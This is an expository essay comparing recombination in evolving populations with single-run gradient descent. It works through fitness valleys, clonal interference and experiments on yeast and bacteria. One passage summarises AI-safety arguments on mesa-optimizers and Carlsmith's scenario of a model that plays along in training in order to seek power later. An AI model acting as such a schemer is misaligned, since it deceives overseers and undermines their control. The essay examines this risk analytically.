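# Recombination and populations in evolution, and what a single gradient-descent run has in their place

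## Two kinds of search: many genomes that mix, and one set of weights that moves

Evolution by natural selection and neural network training are both searches. Each makes small changes to a long list of settings and tends to keep the changes that improve some measure of performance. In evolution, the settings are the letters of a genome and the measure is reproductive success. In training, the settings are the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and the measure is a score on training examples. Evolution searches with a whole population of genomes at once, and sexual organisms mix their genomes when they reproduce. An ordinary training run has only one set of weights, so there is no other set to mix it with.

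The comparison matters in AI safety because researchers use evolution as evidence about what training can produce, including the goals a trained network might end up with.

### One generation of a sexual population

A genotype is the set of genetic variants that an organism carries. A locus is a position in the genome, and the variants that occur there are its alleles. Consider two loci in a hypothetical population of 1,000 single-celled organisms, each with one copy of its genome. At these loci, 800 cells have the genotype ab. Another hundred descend from a cell in which a mutation turned a into A, and have the genotype Ab. The last hundred descend from a different cell, in which b became B, and have the genotype aB. Each of these two groups of a hundred forms a lineage, a chain of descent in which every member inherits from the one before, and no cell in the population has both A and B.

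Mutation supplies new alleles at random, and selection then changes their numbers. If an Ab or aB cell leaves 1.1 offspring for every one that an ab cell leaves, and the population stays at 1,000, the next generation has about 108 cells of each mutant type. If the cells then pair at random, and each offspring takes each locus from either parent with equal chance, about 2.3 per cent of the pairs join an Ab cell with an aB cell, and a quarter of the offspring of those pairs are AB. The population now has about six AB cells where it had none, without any new mutation. Forming a new genome from parts of two or more parent genomes is called recombination. Computer scientists who build the same operation into search algorithms call it crossover.

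Real inheritance mixes genes in more than one way. Parée and Teotónio, in *Experimental tests on the evolution of sex and recombination*, distinguish two processes in organisms whose cells have nuclei. Segregation sends the two chromosomes of a pair into different sex cells, and crossing-over exchanges stretches of DNA between paired chromosomes. Bacteria and viruses also mix genes, though often not as part of reproduction.

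Natural selection does not require this mixing. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard conditions for natural selection: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. A population of bacteria that divide without ever exchanging genes can meet all three conditions, so a search can have a population without recombination.

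### One step of gradient descent

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. An update moves every weight a short way against its slope:

w ← w − α∇L(w)

Here w is the list of weights, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and α the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set.

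A model with two weights is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its weights start at (1, 0). The batch is a single example with inputs (1, 2) and a desired output of 5. The model outputs 1, which is 4 too low, so the squared-error loss is 16. The gradient is (−8, −16), so raising either weight would lower the loss, and raising w₂ would lower it twice as fast. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step changes the weights to (1.4, 0.8), which raises the output to 3 and lowers the loss to 4.

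Both weights moved in the same step, each by an amount the gradient had already determined. Large models are trained the same way. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how training a language model computes a slope for each of billions or trillions of weights on every batch of text. The new weights then overwrite the old ones. A run's single trajectory is the sequence of weight settings it passes through.

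| | Sexual population | Ordinary training run |
|---|---|---|
| Held at one time | Many genomes | One set of weights |
| Source of change | Random mutation | The gradient on a batch of examples |
| How an improvement takes hold | Its carriers leave more offspring | The update overwrites the weights |
| Mixing | Offspring combine parts of two genomes | No second set of weights to mix with |

### Landscapes, epistasis and valleys

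A fitness landscape assigns each possible genotype a fitness, a number that represents reproductive success. With two loci and two alleles at each, there are four genotypes, so a landscape is a list of four values. The table shows two such landscapes.

| Genotype | Fitness when the effects add | Fitness with a valley |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ab | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| aB | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| AB | 1.2 | 1.2 |

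When the effects are additive, A raises fitness by 0.1 whichever allele is at the other locus, and so does B. A population can therefore go from ab to AB through either Ab or aB and gain fitness at each step. In the other landscape, A lowers fitness by 0.1 when paired with b and raises it by 0.3 when paired with B. This is an example of epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. Nowak, Neidhart and colleagues (2014), in *Multidimensional Epistasis and the Transitory Advantage of Sex*, distinguish magnitude epistasis, in which only the size of the effect varies, from sign epistasis, in which the same mutation can be harmful or helpful. A landscape without sign epistasis has a single peak.

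If only one of the two loci showed sign epistasis, a population could still reach AB through mutations that each raise fitness. For example, if Ab had a fitness of 1.1 and only aB were less fit than the start, the population could acquire A first and B afterwards. No such path exists when each mutation is harmful without the other. This is called reciprocal sign epistasis, and *Quantifying the role of population subdivision in evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* (2013) gives it as a source of fitness valleys. A fitness valley is a set of intermediate genotypes, less fit than the start, that separates it from a better combination. *Game changing mutation* defines a valley more strictly, for use in proofs, as two local peaks at least two mutations apart, the second higher than the first, with no other peak on the shortest routes between them.

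Such valleys also occur in real organisms. Kvitek and Sherlock (2011), in *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations*, sequenced yeast that had evolved without sex in the laboratory. They found two mutations, in the genes MTH1 and HXT6/HXT7, that each raised fitness alone, but cells with both did badly. The single mutants are the peaks and the combination lies in the valley, so a cross between them would produce some offspring worse than either parent.

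A valley raises the question of reachability, which is whether a search can get to a solution from where it starts with the moves it has. A solution can exist and still be unreachable. Arthur illustrates this with Lewis Carroll's word ladders, in which a player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every intermediate string must be a word. HEAD and TAIL differ in four letters, but Arthur's ladder between them (HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL) takes five moves because it changes the third letter twice. With a smaller dictionary, there might be no ladder between them.

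### Why people reason from evolution to training

Evolution is the best-known case of a blind process that produced complicated machinery, and the usual explanation is that it accumulated small improvements. Arthur illustrates this with an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, a lock with 23 lettered wheels that opens on the phrase METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to hit the phrase. If each wheel stays in place once it shows the right letter, the expected time is at most 23 × 26 seconds, or about ten minutes. This works with a single lock, so accumulation by itself needs neither a population nor sex. Arthur counts neural networks among the systems that can adapt in this way. But each correct letter in the example helps immediately, so the search never has to cross a valley, where things get worse before they can improve.

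If evolution's small, blind steps could make eyes and brains, then small gradient steps might make elaborate structures inside a network that no engineer specified, and one of those structures could be a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the terms now used for this worry. A mesa-optimizer is a learned algorithm that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and inner alignment is the problem of what that objective will be and how to make it the intended one. An older term for a mesa-optimizer, "optimization daemon", came out of discussions about humans and evolution. Humans are the standard example because evolution selected them for reproduction, yet they invented contraception.

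In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers how SGD could produce a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In one imagined route, the model starts out wanting gold coins within a single training episode and ends up wanting them over all time, which gives it a reason to play along until training is over. SGD would have to make this change through tiny adjustments to the weights that each improve the score. Carlsmith doubts that such a smooth route always exists, but does not rule it out. He also suggests that evolution missed some designs, perhaps including wheels, because it had to build things in a certain order. Evolution can therefore be cited as a reason to doubt that small steps will reach a given design, as well as a reason to expect that they will.

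The forum post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* criticizes the analogy between evolution and gradient descent. It argues that developers choose what a model trains on, much as breeders choose what dogs must be good at, and that a gradient adjusts the weights directly while a breeder waits for a lucky mutation. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the analogy in their book, but they also point out that everything natural selection passed on about building a brain had to go through a genome of roughly 750 megabytes, at a handful of bits per generation, while gradient descent sets every parameter directly.

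### The objection from mixing

Another objection is that the argument from eyes and brains to complex goals in a network leaves out the role of populations. Evolution took its small steps in many lineages at once, and in sexual species recombination combined steps from different lineages in one genome. A training run takes its steps along a single trajectory. On this view, evolution's record shows what small steps can produce across many genomes that mix, but it doesn't show that one set of weights can reach anything comparable.

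The objection rests on two claims. The first is that recombination and diversity let evolution reach things that a lone lineage would have missed or found far too late. The second is that nothing in a training run has the same effect. Mathematical results that equate gradient descent with selection do not settle either claim, at least when the selection acts on one mutating network, as in Whitelam and colleagues' *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020).

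### What recombination does, and what it draws on

"Recombination helps" is too vague to test. Mixing genomes does at least three useful things, and they call for different conditions.

Pooling brings together changes that are each beneficial alone but arose in different lineages. In the earlier example, it produced the six AB cells on the landscape where effects add. Biologists call this advantage the Fisher–Muller effect, after the geneticists Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller. Without recombination, as Nowak and colleagues explain, a double mutant appears only if one of the mutations happens again in a cell that already has the other. Meanwhile the Ab and aB lineages compete, which is called clonal interference, until one displaces the other and the displaced lineage's useful mutation is lost.

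Joint assembly brings together changes that are useful only when all are present, as on the landscape with the valley. Ab and aB cells are now at a disadvantage, but mutation keeps producing a few of them, and an Ab cell may meet an aB cell and have AB offspring. Mixing also breaks up the combination, because an AB cell that mates with one of the many ab cells will often have Ab and aB offspring. *FFPopSim* (2012), which describes a program for simulating large populations, notes that recombination both speeds up the production of complete combinations and breaks them apart.

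Recombination can separate a beneficial mutation from harmful ones inherited with it. Suppose mutation A raises fitness by 0.1 but arises in a cell with another mutation that lowers fitness by 0.06. In an asexual lineage the two stay together, so A spreads only as fast as a net gain of 0.04 allows, and the harmful mutation spreads with it. If the harmful mutation lowered fitness by 0.15, selection would remove both. Recombination can move A into a genome without the harmful mutation, where A has its full advantage of 0.1. Parée and Teotónio report this contrast from yeast experiments. Asexual clones spread with the harmful mutations they carried, while in sexual populations the frequencies of many alleles rose and fell independently.

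Recombination matters only when genomes differ. Two identical parents have offspring identical to themselves however thoroughly their genes mix, and Cooper and Kerr (2016), in *Evolution at 'Sutures' and 'Centers'*, observe that sex needs genetic diversity to have either harmful or beneficial effects. A population stores that diversity. It can hold variants that are not yet useful, so they are already present when conditions change. *Embracing Complexity*, a review of yeast experiments that began with varied populations, found that selection acted on these existing variants before it acted on new mutations. A population can also lose diversity. In a green alga, according to Parée and Teotónio, cutting the population to a small number of survivors reduced the advantage of sex.

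Pooling, joint assembly and separation describe what a process does, so we can look for each of them in machine learning without expecting to find anything like a chromosome. Pooling would combine improvements learned from different examples, or in different networks, into one network. Joint assembly would require training to bring together parts that lower the loss only in combination. Separation would require a way to keep the useful part of a change and drop the harmful part that came with it. The store of diversity might be a set of separately trained networks, or perhaps the many units inside a single wide network.

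## How recombination brings together improvements from different lineages

Fisher in 1930 and Muller in 1932 each argued that pooling improvements from different individuals speeds up adaptation. Their argument holds on the landscape where effects add, with a fitness of 1.0 for ab, 1.1 for Ab and aB, and 1.2 for AB, so it doesn't require a valley or any other epistasis.

### The same two mutations, without sex and with it

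In a population of a million single-celled organisms, all ab, one cell acquires A and another acquires B. A new mutation usually disappears even when it helps, because its few carriers may die before they divide. In simple models, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s escapes this early loss with a probability of about s, which is one in ten for both A and B. If both escape, the Ab and aB lineages grow by about 10 per cent a generation relative to ab and replace it within about 300 generations. Half of the population is then Ab and half is aB.

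Without sex, progress stops there until one of the mutations happens again in the other lineage. If each mutation happens once in 100 million cell divisions, a million cells produce one AB cell every 100 generations on average. About nine in ten of those cells leave no lasting descendants, so the wait for a successful one is around 1,000 generations.

Suppose the cells mate at random instead. Half of the pairs join an Ab cell with an aB cell, and a quarter of the offspring of those pairs are AB. One round of mating therefore produces about 125,000 AB cells, far too many to die out by chance.

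Every step toward AB raises fitness, so the asexual population also gets there, about 1,000 generations later. On a landscape like this one, a population can reach the best genotype without recombination, so recombination only changes how soon it arrives.

The gain in speed also requires large populations, high mutation rates and mutations of small effect, according to *The maintenance of sex*. In a small population with few mutations, A would usually spread to every cell before B first appeared. B would then arise in a cell that already had A, so recombination would not be needed to combine them. Mutations of small effect spread slowly, which leaves more time for others to arise in different lineages.

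### Competition between improvements

The two lineages in the example were equally fit, so neither displaced the other. Suppose instead that B raises fitness by only 0.05. At first both lineages grow, because both are fitter than ab. But as Ab becomes common, the average fitness of the population approaches 1.1, and the aB cells, at 1.05, begin to decline. Eventually B disappears, although it would have benefited every cell in the population. This is clonal interference, and *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a review of laboratory evolution, describes how researchers now observe it directly by sequencing whole populations at intervals.

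Fisher identified a related way that asexual populations lose beneficial mutations. Their lineages usually differ in fitness before a new mutation arises, and a beneficial mutation in a lineage that is already dying out will probably disappear with it. In a sexual population, recombination can move the mutation into a better genome.

Both kinds of waste come from having many separate copies of the genome. Improvements compete only because different individuals carry them, so they would not compete in a search that added every improvement to a single copy. A gradient step does this when it sums the changes computed from different examples.

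Clonal interference is the asexual extreme of a more general effect that the geneticists William Hill and Alan Robertson described in 1966. Loci close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, which geneticists call linkage. Selection is less efficient when it acts on several linked loci at once, and this is called the Hill–Robertson effect. It also occurs in sexual species, because crossovers between nearby loci are rare.

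In the population that is half Ab and half aB, every cell has a fitness of 1.1. The variance in fitness is zero, so selection cannot favour any cell over another, even though their genomes differ. If repeated mating mixes the two loci thoroughly, each of the four genotypes makes up a quarter of the population. Average fitness is still 1.1, but individual values now range from 1.0 to 1.2, with a variance of 0.005. Selection can then make AB more common and remove ab.

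Parée and Teotónio explain why a population tends to have a surplus of Ab and aB genomes rather than of AB and ab. Chance produces both kinds of surplus, but selection quickly removes a surplus of AB and ab, because AB spreads and ab dies out. When the beneficial alleles are in different genomes, the differences in fitness are small, so the surplus lasts. The associations that remain for recombination to break up therefore tend to be the ones that hinder selection.

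A harmful mutation hitchhikes when it spreads because it shares a genome with a more strongly beneficial one. Once every member of an asexual population carries it, only a reverse mutation can restore the harmless allele. Recombination can prevent the harmful mutation from becoming universal, but only while some members of the population still carry the harmless allele.

### How fast a population can adapt

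In *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations*, Richard Neher, Boris Shraiman and Daniel Fisher (2010) calculated how much interference slows adaptation when many beneficial mutations spread at the same time. Their model contains N organisms, each with one copy of its genome. The organisms usually reproduce by dividing, as yeast does, but they also mate with random partners at a rate r, which is roughly an organism's chance of mating in a given generation. Beneficial mutations arise at a rate U per genome, so NU new ones enter the population each generation. Each mutation raises fitness by s, regardless of the rest of the genome. The main version of the model leaves out harmful mutations and assumes that mating shuffles all loci independently.

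Without interference, the speed of adaptation v, which is the rise in average fitness per generation, is a product of three numbers. NU mutations arise, a fraction s of them survive and spread, and each one that spreads adds s to fitness:

v ≈ NUs²

Interference reduces the fraction of new mutations that survive. While a new mutation is still rare, other mutations are spreading and raising the average fitness, so a genome of ordinary fitness soon falls behind. A mutation in that genome disappears with it unless mating moves the mutation into a fitter genome, and the mutation usually has to move several times. The wider the spread of fitness in the population, the harder it is to keep up. In the model, the variance in fitness equals the speed of adaptation, v, so faster adaptation makes it harder for the next mutation to survive. Neher and colleagues therefore had to solve for the speed and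 the chance of survival together.

They found that the simple formula holds when r is well above √(4s²NU). With that much mating, mutations change genomes so often that it hardly matters where they arose. When r is below √(s²NU/log NU), but still well above s, the speed is instead approximately

v ≈ 2r² log(NU) / log²(r/s)

where log is the natural logarithm. The supply of mutations now enters only through its logarithm, while the factor in front grows with the square of the mating rate, apart from the slower change in log²(r/s).

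For example, let s = 0.01 and NU = 25. The upper threshold is √(4 × 0.0001 × 25) = 0.1, or one mating every ten generations. The lower one is √(0.0001 × 25 / 3.22), about 0.028, or one mating every 36 generations. Far above the upper threshold, average fitness rises by v = 0.0025 per generation, so a beneficial mutation takes over the population about once every four generations. The simple formula for v fails at the upper threshold itself, because the first correction lowers v by a fraction 4NUs²/r², which is 4 per cent at r = 0.5 but 100 per cent at r = 0.1.

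In this example, the logarithmic formula applies to at most a narrow range of r, because r must be well above 0.01 but below 0.028. A larger supply of mutations widens the range. If s stays at 0.01, r is 0.1, and NU rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, adaptation would become 100 times as fast without interference. By the logarithmic formula, it becomes only 1.5 times as fast, because almost all of the extra mutations are wasted. Doubling the mating rate from 0.1 to 0.2 at NU = 1,000,000 has a larger effect, making adaptation about 2.4 times as fast.

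Neher and colleagues found that the benefit of recombination increases with population size. The number of beneficial mutations spreading at any time is of the order of (r/s)² log NU. Even 100 such mutations can form about 10³⁰ combinations, so any real population, however large, contains only a tiny sample.

The team checked the theory against simulations of 20,000 individuals, and the two agreed well when mating was frequent. When mating was rare, the theory underestimated the speed of adaptation because the simulated populations contained more very fit individuals than the equations assumed. So when r is low, the formulas predict how the speed changes with N, U and r better than they predict its exact value.

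### A limit set by crossovers

On a real chromosome, mating shuffles some loci more than others. In *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, Weissman and Barton (2012) modeled organisms that reproduce sexually every generation, with loci arranged along a line and crossovers at random points. Geneticists measure the length of such a line in morgans. A stretch of one morgan has one crossover per reproduction on average, and a centimorgan is a hundredth of a morgan.

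Let λ₀ be the number of beneficial mutations per morgan that would take over the population each generation if none interfered with another. In a standard model it equals 2NUs divided by the length of the genome in morgans. Let λ be the number that actually take over. Weissman and Barton's result, as Weissman and Hallatschek (2013), in *The rate of adaptation in large sexual populations with linear chromosomes*, restate it, is

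λ ≈ λ₀ / (1 + 2λ₀)

| Without interference (λ₀) | With interference (λ) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.476 |
| 100 | 0.498 |

However large λ₀ becomes, λ stays below one half, which is one mutation per morgan every two generations, or one per centimorgan every 200. This limit does not depend on population size, mutation rate or the strength of selection, so only a genome with more crossovers can have a higher maximum rate of taking up beneficial mutations.

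The limit is not absolute, because the formula assumes that the effects of different spreading mutations add up and that mutations already on their way to fixation (their spread to every member of the population) are not slowed. In Weissman and Barton's simulations, λ continued to rise above one half when λ₀ was very high, though very slowly. Weissman and Hallatschek later derived a formula for this range by treating the chromosome as a chain of stretches, each so short that crossovers rarely fall inside it while a mutation is spreading. Mutations within a stretch compete as they would in an asexual population, but separate stretches evolve almost independently. For a million organisms with a one-morgan chromosome, s = 0.05 and U = 0.01, λ₀ is 1,000 and their formula gives a λ of about 2.3. That is over four times the earlier limit, but more than 99 per cent of the potential rate is still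 lost.

It is less clear how often natural populations come close to the limit. Weissman and Barton estimated that fruit flies adapt much more slowly than the limit allows. Castellano, Coronado-Zamora and colleagues studied 6,141 fruit fly genes in *Adaptive Evolution Is Substantially Impeded by Hill–Robertson Interference in Drosophila* (2015) and concluded that interference slows adaptation considerably. Both findings can be right, because Weissman and Barton used an average over the whole genome, which they warned could understate interference where selected loci lie close together or crossovers are rare. Their main model also leaves out harmful mutations, which interfere with beneficial ones too.

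### Gene transfer in bacteria

If the Fisher–Muller argument is right, recombination should help more when beneficial mutations are more plentiful, because more of them then compete. Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, tested this in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Some of the bacteria carried the F plasmid, a ring of DNA that can pass from cell to cell and sometimes takes part of the chromosome with it. The control bacteria had the same plasmid without a gene it needs for transfer. Cooper also disabled a DNA repair gene in half of the lines, which raised their mutation rate about 30-fold.

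This gave four treatments with eight lines each. All 32 lines evolved for 1,000 generations in the same glucose medium and at the same population size. Their average gains in fitness were:

| Mutation rate | With gene transfer | Without gene transfer |
|---|---|---|
| High | 43% | 32% |
| Low | 32% | 29% |

Gene transfer added about 11 percentage points at the high mutation rate and 3 at the low one, even though the cells exchanged few genes. Cooper estimated that they exchanged about one gene per 10,000 cells per generation.

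Because only the mutation rate and gene transfer varied, differences in environment or population size cannot explain the pattern. Hitchhiking might explain it, since a high mutation rate also produces more harmful mutations for recombination to remove. To look for competition directly, Cooper followed beneficial mutations in the gene *spoT*. These mutations appeared in four of the high-mutation lines with gene transfer and two of those without. On average, they took 300 generations to go from detection to fixation with gene transfer and 900 without it.

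Cooper then compared cells carrying a *spoT* mutation with cells from the same line and time that lacked it. In the two lines without gene transfer, the carriers' advantage fell from 3.4 to −2.6 per cent in one and from 4.6 to −0.1 per cent in the other. The carriers had not become measurably worse relative to the original strain, so their competitors must have acquired other improvements. The *spoT* mutations still took over both lines eventually, presumably because further beneficial mutations arose in the same lineages. With gene transfer, the carriers' advantage did not shrink significantly.

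This is good evidence of clonal interference. A harmful mutation linked to *spoT* would have been a constant burden, so it could not by itself make the advantage fall over time. But Cooper could not rule out that gene transfer also helped by removing harmful mutations. Cooper also did not observe two competing mutations joining in one genome, but inferred this from the weaker competition. The comparison of fixation times used only six lines, and Cooper's two statistical tests of it gave p-values of 0.018 and 0.066.

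### Every common mutation in yeast

McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016) followed mutations across the whole genome. They evolved six sexual and twelve asexual yeast populations, each with an effective size of about 100,000, for about 1,000 generations. The cells normally divided without sex, but every 90 generations they made the sexual populations mate and form spores. Each population started from a single clone, so almost all of the variation came from new mutations.

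The sexual populations gained fitness faster. To find out why, the researchers sequenced four populations of each kind every 90 generations. In the asexual populations, groups of mutations with unrelated functions rose and fell in frequency together because they were in the same lineage. Some of these groups became common and then died out when a fitter lineage overtook them. In the sexual populations, mutations mostly rose and fell independently.

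Selection also sorted the mutations better in the sexual populations. Only 27 of the 167 mutations detected there became fixed (16 per cent), compared with 143 of 183 (78 per cent) in the asexual populations. Synonymous mutations leave the protein unchanged and usually have little effect on fitness. In the asexual populations, 20 of 27 became fixed, about the same proportion as for mutations that alter a protein, but none became fixed in the sexual populations.

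To find out which of the fixed mutations were harmful, the researchers crossed evolved cells with their ancestors, which placed each mutation in many different genomes, and measured whether it became more or less common over 70 generations. They also rebuilt some of the mutations individually. Several clearly harmful mutations had become fixed in the asexual populations by hitchhiking with beneficial ones. The sexual populations had fixed none, with one apparent exception. A mutation in the gene *MET2* was harmful in the ancestor but beneficial in the evolved genome where it had spread, an example of sign epistasis.

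The experiment controlled for several other explanations. The asexual populations went through conditions as close as possible to those of the sexual cycle, but without mating. Each sexual population consisted of two subpopulations that the researchers combined every 90 generations, which might have increased its effective size. To test this, they combined pairs of asexual subpopulations in the same way, and these adapted no faster than asexual subpopulations that stayed separate.

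The yeast experiment provides evidence of both pooling and separation. It does not show how much each contributed to the faster adaptation, because mating did both at once. The sequencing also missed mutations that never reached a frequency of about 10 per cent, which would include beneficial mutations that were outcompeted early. There may therefore have been more clonal interference in the asexual populations than the sequencing detected.

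### How much sex is enough

More mixing does not always bring faster adaptation. Parée and Teotónio describe an experiment in which yeast populations that started with a lot of variation adapted better with sex than without it, but equally well whether they mated every 40 or every 120 generations. In a green alga, two rounds of sex produced more adaptation than one, and a third round added nothing. The benefit of sex in yeast also depended on temperature, since it helped populations adapt to growth at a stressful 37°C but made no difference at 30°C, where the cells already grew well.

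The theory accounts for part of this. Once mating is frequent enough to remove most interference, the supply of beneficial mutations limits adaptation, and further mixing speeds it up very little. A population that already suits its environment may have few beneficial mutations to bring together. Mixing can also break up combinations of alleles that work well together. In several of the alga experiments, average fitness fell immediately after a round of sex, before selection on the new variation raised it again.

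## When recombination helps or hinders combinations that pay only when complete

In a fitness valley, selection keeps removing the single mutants that recombination would have to bring together, and recombination also breaks up finished combinations. Suppose one AB cell appears among ab cells on the earlier landscape with a valley, where ab has a fitness of 1.0 and AB has 1.2. The cells mate every generation and mix their loci freely. The AB cell leaves 1.2 times as many offspring as an ab cell, but mating with ab cells halves the share that are AB, so each AB cell leaves about 0.6 AB cells and the genotype dies out. In an asexual population, the same cell would leave 1.2 AB cells, and its descendants could take over.

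An asexual population also reaches AB on the additive landscape, but later. If recombination lets evolution reach combinations that a lone lineage would miss, the effect should show up in fitness valleys. According to the theory, recombination can speed up the crossing of a valley or practically prevent it, depending mainly on how often the loci recombine.

### How an asexual population crosses

Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, analyzed the simplest valley. A population of N organisms, each with one copy of its genome, starts with genotype ab, which has fitness 1. Ab and aB have fitness 1 − δ, and AB has fitness 1 + s. Each of the two mutations happens at rate μ per organism per generation. The recombination rate between the two loci, r, ranges from 0, when offspring always inherit both loci from the same parent, to 0.5,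 when the loci are on different chromosomes.

Without recombination, small and large populations cross the valley differently. In a small population, a harmful mutation can spread to every member by chance (drift). The whole population is then in the valley, where the other mutation is beneficial. In a large population, single mutants almost always stay rare, but there are enough of them that one eventually acquires the second mutation, and its AB descendants take over. In this process, called stochastic tunnelling, there is never a time when most members are less fit than at the start.

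Weissman and colleagues' main example has N = 10⁸, μ = 2 × 10⁻⁹, δ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and s = 0.05. The time that an asexual population needs follows from a short calculation:

- New single mutants of either type arise at a rate of 2Nμ = 0.4 per generation.
- Because of the small disadvantage δ, each one founds a lineage that dies out. Added up over all generations, the lineage has 1/δ = 20,000 members on average.
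- Each member has a chance μ of producing an AB mutant, and each AB mutant has a chance of about s of escaping early loss. A lineage therefore succeeds with a probability of 20,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.05, or two in a million.
- The expected wait is 1/(0.4 × 0.000002), or about 1.25 million generations.

Most of these lineages last only a few generations. If the single mutants had no disadvantage, a lineage would survive for T generations with a probability of about 1/T, and a survivor would have about T members by then. A lineage that survived for about 1/√(μs) generations, which is 100,000 here, would be likely to produce a successful double mutant. Selection against the single mutants slows the crossing by making it very unlikely that a lineage lasts much longer than 1/δ, or 20,000 generations. This selection would hardly matter if δ were well below √(μs). A mutation can therefore be harmful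 enough for selection to keep it rare and still have almost no effect on how quickly a population crosses a valley.

Tunnelling requires a population but not recombination. It works because worse variants survive for a while alongside the majority, which cannot happen in a search that holds only one solution at a time.

### The best recombination rate

Recombination can also make AB when an Ab organism mates with an aB organism. The number of AB offspring from such matings is proportional to r. But a new AB organism will usually mate with an ab organism, and recombination then breaks up a fraction r of its AB offspring. Its lineage therefore grows at about s − r instead of s, and its chance of escaping early loss falls in the same way.

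The speed of crossing increases with the product r(s − r), which is largest when r is half of s. With s = 0.05, the product is 0.0004 at r = 0.01, 0.000625 at r = 0.025, and 0.0004 at r = 0.04. It reaches zero at r = 0.05, where recombination breaks up AB genotypes as fast as selection multiplies them.

At the best recombination rate, the population in the example crosses the valley about 20 times faster than without sex, in very roughly 60,000 generations. The gain is limited because Ab and aB lineages have to be present at the same time. Each type arises only about once every five generations, and most of these lineages soon disappear, so the crossing is often delayed until a large lineage of each type is present.

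The gain from recombination also depends on how harmful the single mutants are. When they are almost neutral, large lineages of them are common enough for the asexual route to work well, and in another of Weissman and colleagues' examples the best recombination rate only halved the crossing time. When δ exceeds about half of s, both kinds of single mutant are so rare that they hardly ever meet, and any recombination slows the crossing. Recombination helps most when the harm is intermediate, where it can shorten the crossing time by several orders of magnitude.

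### Too much recombination

When r is far above s, AB genotypes break up faster than they can multiply. A and B soon end up in separate genomes, and selection acts on each according to its average effect. If a fraction x of the population carries B, then A has an average advantage of

x(s + 2δ) − δ

A is harmful while B is rare, and becomes beneficial only when x exceeds about δ/s. The same holds for B when A is rare. In the example, δ/s is 0.001, so each allele needs about 100,000 copies before selection favours the other. Mutation and selection keep each at about Nμ/δ = 4,000 copies on average. To cross the valley, both alleles must become about 25 times as common by chance while selection acts against them.

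Chance fluctuations are relatively smaller in larger populations, so the waiting time τ grows exponentially with N:

log τ ≈ Nδ²/s

The formula leaves out smaller terms and applies when r is much larger than s, and δ is smaller than s but large enough for selection to outweigh drift and new mutation. In the example, Nδ²/s is 5, so the formula gives a slowdown of e⁵, or about 150 times. Weissman and colleagues give a similar result for unlinked loci, with the crossing taking about 200 times as long as without sex, or roughly 250 million generations. In a population ten times as large, the exponent would be 50 and the factor about 5 × 10²¹. A large population that recombines these loci freely would in effect never acquire the combination, although it would acquire A and B quickly if each were useful alone.

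Larger populations cross the valley faster if they are asexual or recombine little, because they produce more mutants. When recombination is frequent and the valley is this deep, larger populations cross more slowly. In shallower valleys, frequent recombination creates about as many successful combinations as it destroys, so crossing takes about as long as it would without sex.

Recombination may still increase the total number of valley crossings, because it makes shallow valleys easier to cross. Weissman and colleagues point out that it does the most damage in deep valleys, which asexual populations rarely cross either. Recombination is also less frequent between sites that are close together. In fruit flies, two sites 100 DNA letters apart have an r of about 10⁻⁶, so a combination within one gene can hold together even in a species that always reproduces sexually. The theory predicts fewer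 successful combinations between distant loci. Weissman and colleagues cite evidence that, in natural populations, pairs of mutations which offset each other's harm are less common at distant sites.

### A temporary advantage on rugged landscapes

A fitness landscape with many loci can have many peaks and valleys. To study recombination on such landscapes, Nowak and colleagues simulated sexual and asexual populations with 16 loci. Each genotype's fitness was a random number plus a term that rose steadily with distance from a reference genotype. Larger random numbers made the landscape more rugged. Both populations started at the reference genotype, where fitness was low, and several mutations occurred each generation.

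Sexual populations did slightly worse than asexual ones at first, because recombination spread them over many genotypes, some of them unfit. They then gained fitness faster by combining beneficial mutations, and on landscapes that were not too rugged they became fitter than the asexual populations. But their fitness soon levelled off, while the asexual populations kept improving slowly. On the rugged landscapes, the asexual populations always overtook them eventually.

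The sexual populations had stopped at local peaks. From a peak, each route to a fitter genotype crosses a valley, and each valley has a recombination rate above which escape becomes extremely slow. A population that recombines faster than all of these rates is stuck, for the same reason as in the two-locus model. In some simulations, moderate recombination increased the number of escapes, but it made no visible difference to the fittest genotype the population found.

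The advantage of sex lasts longer when there are more loci, because a genotype with more neighbours is less likely to be fitter than all of them. It is unclear whether this would prevent trapping in a real genome with thousands of genes. On nearly additive landscapes, the distance a population covered before it got stuck grew roughly in proportion to the number of loci, so trapping would rarely matter in a large genome. On very rugged landscapes, the distance seemed to grow only with the logarithm of that number, so trapping would remain important.

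The advantage can also last indefinitely if the landscape keeps changing. Nowak and colleagues replaced the random fitness values at intervals, so old peaks disappeared and the population had to adapt again. Sex helped most when the time between changes was about as long as a sexual population took to get stuck. If the landscape stayed the same long enough for asexual populations to catch up, sex was a disadvantage.

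### Landscapes from real organisms

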